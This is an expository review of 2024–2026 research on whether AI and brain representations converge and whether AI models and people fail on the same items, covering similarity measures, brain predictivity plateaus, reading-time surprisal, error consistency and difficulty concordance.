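Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks get higher similarity scores without being more similar. The first is through width, the number of units in a layer. With many units and few test items, even two unrelated sets of random numbers appear to vary together. This affects centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the complete tables of similarities between items and gives most weight to the broadest differences. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. The chance score for mutual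 nearest neighbors doesn't depend on width.

The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models therefore have more chances to match by luck, from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold c such that shuffled captions produce a higher score only about 5% of the time. If the original score s is above c, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c); otherwise it is zero. For example, an original score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score stays at 1.

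They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated strongly with the language model's ability (0.86). Afterward, the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on the overall layout or on how far apart the neighbors are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

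*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbors is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items into a single network, using the 1,023 links with the shortest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two models share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs still matched better than chance, and the match generally improved with the models' capacity. The models' agreement about which items are related is therefore not only local.

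You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remained, and the improvement with capacity became weaker. These percentages overstate the disagreement, because at this setting a 1% difference in length removes more than 60% of a link's credit. At the most tolerant setting, where a link loses half its credit if it is twice as long in one model as in the other, about 85% of both scores remained. The models therefore agree roughly, but not precisely, about distances.

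The choice of test items also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation combines a trained model with its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed how much the choice of items can change the result. In a collection of 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbors may not be very close to it, and two models can agree on them simply because the collection contains nothing closer.

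Enlarging the collection to 15 million images and captions lowered the score for ten neighbors from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but very low. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself still worked.

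When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbors to 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that held up in Gröger and colleagues' tests was about broad neighborhoods. The same limit applies to the results of You and colleagues, who used the same 1,024 pairs.

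Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether stronger models still agree more with vision models. The improvement had leveled off when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but it partly continued when they used two older measures of how well a model predicts ordinary text.

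A coarse match might still help someone predict a system's behavior. If a network puts dogs close to wolves and far from trucks, it will probably mistake a dog for a wolf more often than for a truck, as a person would. But this doesn't help much in predicting which photographs of dogs it will get wrong.

### Comparing networks with brains

Most of these tests compare vision models with language models, which learn from very different material. A vision model and the human visual system have more in common, since both take in images. Raugel and colleagues tested what makes their representations similar by training versions of DINOv3 from scratch and changing one factor at a time. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography recordings from another four. Magnetoencephalography measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when a response happens.

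Training made the largest difference. The average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and reached half its final value within the first 2% of training. Size mattered much less. Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the score from 0.096 to 0.107.

Raugel and colleagues also trained three otherwise identical models on 10 million images each. One was trained on ordinary photographs, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the one trained on photographs ended up closest. This supports the explanation based on shared data, since people grow up seeing streets and faces, not cells. The partial success of the other two suggests that some visual features, such as edges, are useful for almost any kind of image.

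The order of processing matched too. DINOv3's early layers best predicted the brain's earliest responses, and its late layers best predicted later ones, with a correlation of 0.96 between a layer's depth and the timing of the response it best predicted. Nobody had trained the model to match this order. However, DINOv3 processes images in successive stages by design, and Raugel and colleagues tested no other family of models.

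*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis on language models. If size, ability and breadth of training push models toward a representation that the brain shares, these factors should predict which models resemble the brain most. The paper reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used linear prediction.

Most of the evidence showed that larger and more capable models tended to predict brain activity better, as did models that had learned from several kinds of data, such as text and images together. The evidence was mixed on whether training on a wider range of tasks helped. One study found that training models to follow many kinds of instructions improved their match to brain activity by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit after accounting for model size.

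One reviewed study, by Lin, Zhu and Schuler, casts doubt on the effect of size. A larger model gives the fitting procedure more numbers, which could improve the prediction even if the model had learned nothing. When they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study, models trained on only 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

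López-Cardona and colleagues read each study and judged whether it supported the hypothesis, and the studies used different measures and recordings. Their review therefore shows a general tendency but doesn't estimate how large it is. It also leaves out purely visual research, where some of the most accurate models predict brain activity less well than earlier ones.

Another weakness of linear prediction is that it can't show which model works most like a brain if nearly all of them get similar scores. According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), models with drastically different designs and training now match neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping from model to brain is flexible.

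Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, examined how closely people's brains match one another. They used fMRI recordings from eight people, each of whom had seen up to 10,000 photographs, most of them several times. For each person, they trained a program to turn the scans into a compact code that stayed the same when the person saw the same photograph again. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's codes with another's, using only the overall shape of the two sets of codes and no information about which of the two people's codes came from the same photograph.

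For the test, they used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. They took one person's code for a photograph, rotated it, and checked whether the closest code in another person belonged to the same photograph. They also mapped the final layers of four AI models onto each person's codes, this time using matched images to fit the mapping:

| Comparison | Correct photograph found first |
|---|---|
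| One person to another, by rotation, without matched images | 82% |
| Best AI model to a person, by a mapping close to a rotation | 29% |
| Best AI model to a person, by a flexible linear mapping | 51% |
| Chance | 0.2% |

The models did far better than chance but worse than another person's brain, even though their mappings used matched images. Unlike a rotation, which preserves all distances, a flexible mapping can stretch some directions and shrink others. The models did better with the flexible mapping, which suggests that they contain much of the information in the brain's responses but arrange it differently.

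Some of the gap between people and models may come from the method. The same kind of program produced everyone's codes, which may have made people look more alike. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also used only the models' final layers, whereas López-Cardona and colleagues found that middle layers of language models usually match the brain better.

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models that learn directly from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. They ran the models on recordings of six people watching 180 minutes of a television comedy. The models whose representations best captured standard features of the EEG signal were also more similar to models from other families. They matched language models better on CKA too, but not consistently on mutual nearest neighbors. Gröger and colleagues had found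 the opposite for vision and language models, where the similarity in nearest neighbors remained after correction but the similarity on CKA mostly did not. The difference may not mean much with six people and 14 models, but it is another sign that conclusions about convergence depend on the measure.

### Similar representations, different uses

Suppose two networks encode photographs of mushrooms in exactly the same way, but their final layers give every mushroom opposite labels, one "edible" and the other "poisonous". All three measures would still give a perfect score, because they compare only the representations and not the labels.

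*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for linear networks, a simplified kind without nonlinear functions. Changing only the later layers of such a network can change what it computes, while the representation in the layer under study stays the same. Good linear prediction therefore doesn't imply that two systems do the same thing. One network's internal activity could also predict another's poorly even when both computed the same function, particularly when the first network's representation was specific to the task and the other's was not.

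Brains raise a similar problem. A statistical program may extract information from a brain area's activity even if the area can't pass that information on to the rest of the brain. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that such information plays no role in behavior. Yet a model that matches this activity still scores better on linear prediction.

Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using an old puzzle from philosophy. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs, making its response to the horse an error, or represents something broader that includes badly lit horses. On the theories they favor, the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. They recommend studying how a network's parts use its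 representations to carry out particular tasks, which similarity scores don't show.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as the similarity between two representations approaches its maximum, they almost certainly support nearly the same accuracy on a task. Representations that were much less alike often supported the same accuracy too. The near-certainty applies only to almost identical representations, and no comparison between a network and a brain has found similarity close to that level. Systems with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Two systems that each classify 90% of images correctly could fail on entirely different images, so researchers have to compare the errors directly.

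## Does the resemblance to brains and people fade as systems improve?

If greater ability pushes networks toward the representations brains use, as Huh and colleagues proposed, the most capable systems should also be the most brain-like. Vision models fit this expectation for several years. In the early 2010s, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize objects could predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing. Networks that recognized objects better also predicted this activity better. Many neuroscientists hoped that ordinary engineering progress would keep producing better models of the brain.

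### Vision models beyond 70% accuracy

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that this trend has reversed. They used Brain-Score, a public benchmark of brain predictivity, which is how much of the variation in recorded brain responses a model's internal activity can predict. They compared brain predictivity with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. Brain predictivity rose until accuracy reached about 70%, at which point models could predict about half of the variation in IT responses, and it fell among more accurate models.

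They then tested hundreds of models from a public library covering a decade of computer vision. About 30% of these models (111) recognized objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019. Among the less accurate models, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better predictions of brain responses. Among the more accurate models, none of the factors the researchers checked, including size, number of layers, type of design and training data, explained the differences in how well they predicted brain responses.

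To find out why, Linsley and colleagues compared the parts of an image that people and networks use. In ClickMe, an online game they had built, players teach a virtual student to recognize objects by highlighting the most informative parts of each picture. Different players highlighted much the same parts. For the networks, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the decision, which gave a map they could compare with the players' highlights. The closest match came from a network trained to resist small distortions designed to cause errors. Its maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. The match dropped steeply in more accurate models, which relied more on background textures, overall image statistics and even written labels.

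Such differences could make failures hard to foresee. If a model recognizes a type of camera partly by the watermark that sellers put on their photographs, it may fail when the watermark is missing. A person who looks only at the camera would have no reason to expect the failure. The maps are an imperfect guide, though, because ClickMe records what people consider informative, and sensitivity to single pixels doesn't fully describe how a network reaches a decision.

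The evidence from neurons is limited too, because the recordings came from two monkeys that each saw just 14 images, and from areas that researchers had chosen for their response to faces. The 2025 study used the same recordings as *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), which had already reported the decline in a test of 135 models. In that test, a network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses only as well as one with 74.3%.

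### A plateau instead of a decline

Public models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a trend among them. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models of their own. They varied the design, the size and the amount of training data, from one image per category to the full dataset. They measured how well each model predicted neurons in four visual areas of monkeys, including IT. They also measured one form of behavioral alignment, which is how closely a system's responses match those of people. Using 240 images, they compared which objects each model mistook for each other with which ones people do.

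They summarized the results in two formulas, where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 is a perfect score:

brain predictivity ≈ 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioral alignment ≈ 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks toward zero. Brain predictivity therefore levels off at 0.48, while behavioral alignment keeps rising toward 1. For example, increasing the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations raises brain predictivity from 0.42 to 0.44 and behavioral alignment from 0.39 to 0.47.

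Behavioral alignment rises slowly, however. By the same formula, halving the remaining distance to a perfect score takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf also caution that the curves may not hold beyond the range of models they trained.

More data helped more than larger models did. With ten times as much computation, the best overall match would come from using about five times as many training images and doubling the size of the network. The benefit was smallest in the earliest visual areas, larger in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and largest for behavior. Different network designs varied widely in how well they matched at first, but reached similar levels with enough training.

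*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight sets of brain recordings, three from monkeys and five from people. Brain predictivity leveled off in all eight. Twelve public models that the researchers hadn't used to fit the curves also followed them, including some that were much larger and trained on up to 2.2 billion images. Among models with at least 40% accuracy, the more accurate ones still predicted the brain better on average, with a correlation of about 0.7. The study didn't measure behavior, so it doesn't test whether behavioral alignment keeps rising.

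The height of the plateau depends partly on how much brain data researchers have. Scores rose steadily as Gokce and colleagues used more recordings to fit the mapping from model to brain. For four of the human datasets, their curves predict a perfect score with unlimited recordings. The 0.48 in the earlier study therefore doesn't mean networks capture 48% of what the visual system does.

### Why the studies disagree

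The Brain-Score analysis and the scaling studies both use one set of IT recordings, so different neurons can't explain why the first found a decline and the second a plateau. The choice of models probably matters more. Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score, and the model at the peak came from a workshop devoted to the benchmark, so the peak may partly reflect models that researchers designed to score well on it. The falling line also tracks only the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, and their scores can fall even if the typical model's score doesn't.

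The controlled studies could miss a decline in brain predictivity among the most accurate models, because a correlation across all models above 40% accuracy could stay positive even if predictivity fell somewhat among those above 70%. The most accurate public models were also trained differently from the controlled ones, which could explain a decline. The evidence for a plateau is therefore stronger than the evidence for a decline, but neither group of studies found that brain predictivity keeps rising at its earlier rate.

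The studies also measured different things. Gokce and Schrimpf looked at which objects a model confuses, while ClickMe shows which parts of an image people consider important. Both trends could be real, since a model could mistake a dog for a wolf, as people do, while relying on the snow behind the animal.

A network's similarity to the brain can appear to decline because of the size of the test images. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) tested networks that had learned from images 32 pixels wide. For networks trained with backpropagation, similarity to the earliest visual area of the cortex fell from 0.053 to 0.023 during training when measured with images 224 pixels wide, but didn't change when measured with images 32 pixels wide. Networks with two other learning rules lost similarity even at the smaller size, so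 resolution doesn't explain every decline. It is also unlikely to explain the decline Linsley and colleagues found, since image size was among the factors they checked.

A plateau can also mean that a test can no longer detect improvement. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that in almost all the areas of human visual cortex it examined, the best vision models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did. At that point, linear prediction can't show further improvement. On the stricter test by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, another person's brain still matched a person's brain responses much better than any model did.

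### Reading times

Language models learn to predict the next word, and readers do something similar. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can check whether the words that a model finds improbable are also the ones that slow people down. They use a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. Researchers first predict how long people spend reading each word from simple facts such as its length and how common it is. Then they add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves.

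At first, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found that better predictors explained reading times worse. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that current models predict words much better than readers can.

One explanation is long-term memory. Models learn from far more text than anyone reads, and they retain more of it. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model will probably give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers don't know the answer and will slow down at the word. A study of reading times supports this explanation. It found that names were much less surprising to models than to readers, and that the gap was wider for larger models.

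The other is short-term memory. A transformer can look back at every earlier word in its input, while readers forget. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people can't predict them nearly as accurately. Models may also be able to consider several readings of a sentence at once. In "The old man the boat", most people take "man" as a noun and have to start again when they find it is the verb. Model probabilities imply only mild difficulty. As *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) explains, researchers compare these probabilities with human reading times by estimating how much time each unit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, then applying that rate to the misleading ones.

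Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. In several experiments, restricting a model's access to earlier words brought it closer to human reading times, but at least one experiment had the opposite result.

Reading times may also reflect something simpler than memory, such as how often short word sequences occur. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models predict reading times best when their word predictions resemble those based on counts of short word sequences. It cites earlier work in which models predicted reading times less well after training on more than about 2 billion words. If reading times depend mostly on these local patterns, a model could predict them worse because it has learned more about the text's meaning, even though people understand that meaning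 too.

The decline doesn't appear in every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same Chinese text and compared them with the eye movements of people reading three kinds of material. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of total reading time. The datasets differ in size, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

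| Material | 14 million weights | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models were better at explaining how people read the novel but much worse at explaining how they read the encyclopedia-style passages. This would make sense if models differ from readers because of their factual knowledge, since encyclopedias contain more facts to memorize, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. All five models are tiny by current standards.

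### Sentences that people misunderstand

Asking people and models the same question about the same sentence measures difficulty more directly than reading times do. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, did this with garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward a wrong interpretation. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did, so the researchers counted "no" as correct. People answered only 37% of such questions correctly across all versions of the sentences, but 95% of simple questions such as whether the deer ran into the woods.

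In every model family, larger models ranked individual items by difficulty in an order closer to the human one. Even small models ranked the broad types of sentence much as people did, so the improvement with size was in the finer distinctions. That is encouraging for predicting single cases, but only ten people answered each question, so the human ranking of individual items is rough.

The same researchers then tested 31 models on seven difficult sentence structures (*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025). Four were kinds of garden path. The others included sentences with nested clauses and sentences with two easily confused people, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain". Larger models again tended to rank the structures by difficulty more as people did. The highest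 correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. With seven structures, that means its ranking matched people's except for two pairs of neighbors that were swapped.

But the strongest models lost another human pattern. People did better on the easier version of each difficult sentence. Very weak models did badly on both versions and very strong models did well on both, so only models in between showed the human gap. The strength at which models lost the gap depended on the sentence structure. Almost all of OpenAI's models had lost it for sentences with two easily confused people, but most still showed it for garden-path sentences.

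### Neurons, behavior and limits

A system can become less like people in several ways. Its internal activity may stop getting better at predicting the activity of neurons. Its behavior may become less like people's, for example in which objects it confuses or which sentences are hardest for it. It may also lose human limits, such as forgetting the start of a long sentence or not knowing where Elvis was born.

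A model's resemblance to brains and its resemblance to people's behavior can change in different directions. As vision models grew, their mistakes became more like people's, but their match to neural activity leveled off. In language, most of the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed found that larger models predict brain activity better, while other researchers found that larger models explain people's reading times less well.

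If a model ranks sentences by difficulty as people do, someone trying to predict its failures can guess which of two sentences is more likely to cause an error. But the ranking doesn't show how often a model without human limits will make errors. People's average scores on the seven structures ranged from 13% to 42%, while GPT-5's ranged from 32% to 100% with its thinking effort set to low. Some of GPT-5's advantage came from the test conditions, because people saw the words one at a time and had five seconds to answer, while the model had the whole sentence.

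This range of scores makes GPT-5 hard to judge from a few examples. It scored 98% on nested clauses and 100% on sentences with two easily confused people, both of which strain human memory. A user who saw those results would probably expect it to understand the sentence about the man and the deer, but it scored 32% on sentences of that type. With more thinking, it reached 87%, and newer models may do better. Most people made the same mistake, but no person would do almost perfectly on the other sentences, and that performance would have misled the user.

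## Do AI systems and people fail on the same things?

If a model fails on different items than people do, anyone who predicts its failures from experience with people will expect them on the wrong items, even if the model is as accurate as a person.

### Error consistency

The usual measure of overlap in errors is error consistency, written κ (kappa). It captures how often two systems are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

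κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose that each is right on 90% of 1,000 images. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 900 images, the observed agreement is 0.90:

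κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

In this example, each system makes 100 errors and they share 50 of them, compared with the 10 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means the systems fail on exactly the same images. Two people don't reach 1 either, so the fair comparison for the κ between an AI system and a person is the κ between two people.

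A difference in accuracy also limits κ. If one system is 90% accurate and the other 70%, κ can't exceed about 0.41, even if the better system fails only where the worse one does.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced this way of comparing networks with people, and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) turned it into a public benchmark with more than 50 models. The gap was still wide in *LAION-C* (2025), which reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models and people.

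*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the benchmark's data. In the original experiments, people and networks sorted images into 16 categories. Researchers had blurred the images, lowered their contrast or distorted them in other ways, because people and networks make too few errors on clear images to compare. Xu and colleagues ranked the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. On the hardest images, people were guessing and didn't make the same errors as each other. On images that were hard but still recognizable, no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

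Models trained on images and text together were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks, whose layout comes from the visual cortex, did better than vision transformers at one level of difficulty and worse at another, so the more biological layout gave no general advantage. The models looked more human on a stricter measure, which counts how often two systems choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. On moderately difficult images, several models matched people's wrong answers almost as often as other people did.

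Some recent models have reached the human level of κ on at least one test. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 filled silhouettes of objects, with no texture or inner detail, and compared the models' errors with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those were also as consistent with people as people were with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ. The other 30 typically reached 78% of the human level.

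Highly accurate models can therefore make human-like errors, but they don't reliably do so. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its κ was 0.38. A model's resemblance to people on one task was also a poor predictor of its resemblance on another. Across four tasks, including counting groups of colored dots and picking the odd object out, correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

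The visual mistakes AI models make have changed over the past decade. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) had nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 scenes. The early models often missed important objects, misnamed them or mentioned things that weren't there. The recent ones rarely did, but they sometimes depended on different parts of a picture than people did. The researchers found this by covering about a third of each picture at a time and seeing which covered region changed the description most. A user comparing nearly identical descriptions from a model and a person wouldn't notice this difference until something hid the part the model depended on.

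### Difficulty for people and for models

A model's failures could be predictable even if they didn't match people's. It would help if the model failed more often on items that people find harder, which is called difficulty concordance. It would help even more if the model practically never failed on items below some level of difficulty.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and did practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers asked people how likely an average person was to fail on such items, and used the answers to place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and adding 24,427 and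 7,120 scored 35.

In nearly every case, the models' accuracy fell as items became harder for people, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where the models would do worse. But there was almost no range of difficulty where the models could be trusted to be right. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and still made errors on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

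The failures also became harder to notice, because later models gave plausible wrong answers where early ones had often produced text that didn't answer the question. The models also didn't decline to answer much more often as the questions got harder.

Zhou and colleagues did not cover models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues separately collected dozens of similar failures in models released in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but described them as anecdotal.

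For a much newer model, there are results from van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*. Their 200 puzzles each give three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three people attempted every puzzle, so the researchers could group the puzzles by how many of them succeeded:

| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
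|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

The newer model still failed almost six times as often on the puzzles that none of the three people solved as on those that all three solved. Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier study, it also improved a great deal on the easy puzzles, where the error rate fell from about 21% to 5%. It could still fail a puzzle that all three people had solved.

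People and the model also differed in what they did when stuck. The best human solver left 47 of 79 missed puzzles blank. GPT-5.6 Sol left only 7 unanswered of the 28 that the researchers first marked wrong, and in those cases it had reached its length limit while rechecking the same candidates. A wrong word can be harder to recognize as a failure than a blank.

### How closely the two kinds of difficulty are related

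Several studies have measured how closely the failures of AI systems and people correlate. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Using data from 10,000 players, they found that the words players missed more often were also the ones models missed more often, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42.

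*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small models on code made deliberately hard to read. Correlations with human accuracy were between 0.30 and 0.47 for models trained in step-by-step reasoning, and near zero for models tuned for coding or following instructions. The correlation was about 0.52 both in *RIDE* (2025), which compared the difficulty ratings of 2,000 mathematics problems with the errors of 35 models, and in *HUME* (2025), which compared human and model scores on 19 combinations of language and text task.

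Correlations of this size help only a little in predicting a single case. If difficulty for people and difficulty for the model both follow a bell curve, and you pick two items at random, a correlation of 0.3 means that the item people find harder is also harder for the model about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard benchmark questions are for models from the pattern of their right and wrong answers, then compared this with human-based measures of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps. On most datasets the correlation was weak or absent, and for some measures on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it was negative.

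*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. Questions on which human graders often disagreed were no harder for the models to grade than other questions, and some of the questions people graded most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look. Hardy's 890 results cover only ten exam questions, and the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction. Graders may also disagree because the marking scheme is vague, not because the question is hard. The number of steps in a solution is only an indirect measure of difficulty, whereas the Spelling Bee data record how players performed.

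The range of difficulty in a test probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues used addition problems with numbers from one to a hundred digits long, and almost any system will do worse on the longest ones. In a benchmark where every question is hard for most people, the remaining differences in difficulty may depend more on what a particular model happened to learn.

### The kinds of mistakes

People and models could fail on different items and still make the same kinds of mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The study used answers from more than 1,700 people and from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS-120B run at three levels of effort.

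The researchers looked for short programs that reproduce the wrong answers. They started with a program that carries out the correct rule and had a language model suggest changes to a few of its lines. They kept an altered program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that the person or model had given. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and, depending on the model, for 51% to 63% of the model errors.

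In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to color the rightmost shape red instead. That simpler rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

Many errors by people and models followed this pattern. The programs behind them were usually simpler than the correct one, and some fitted only part of the evidence. The most common fault was applying the right action based on the wrong feature, as in the example. It accounted for about 45% of the human errors that the programs reproduced, and for 43% to 64% of the models' errors.

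LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from a program whether a person or a model had made the error. They scored the classifiers by how often they rated a random model error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.65 and 0.69 overall. They were between 0.57 and 0.63, not reliably better than guessing, for Qwen3.5-27B and for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, both of which were more accurate than people.

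The test could have missed real differences. The classifiers used only simple counts of the operations in each program, and the comparison covered 56 puzzles. It also excluded errors that no small change to the correct program could reproduce, and the strangest errors may be among them.

Even so, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and those of each of four sets of model answers was 0.30 to 0.34. The four sets correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82, although three of them came from the same model. A person might well find one of these wrong answers familiar, but would have had trouble guessing which puzzles the model would get wrong.

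In everyday reasoning, people and language models fail on some of the same individual questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both groups choose the ending in which the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, "colder" is the better ending, but both groups often choose "warmer".

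People were right only 71% of the time, and small changes in wording made a large difference. In another test, 79% of people realized that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% realized the same about stew. People who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so inattention can't explain most of the errors.

Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model that fitted the human data best, did worse on the same types of scenario as people did. The correlation was 0.89 across 22 combinations of scenario type and question format, but 0.40 across scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as coffee instead of stew.

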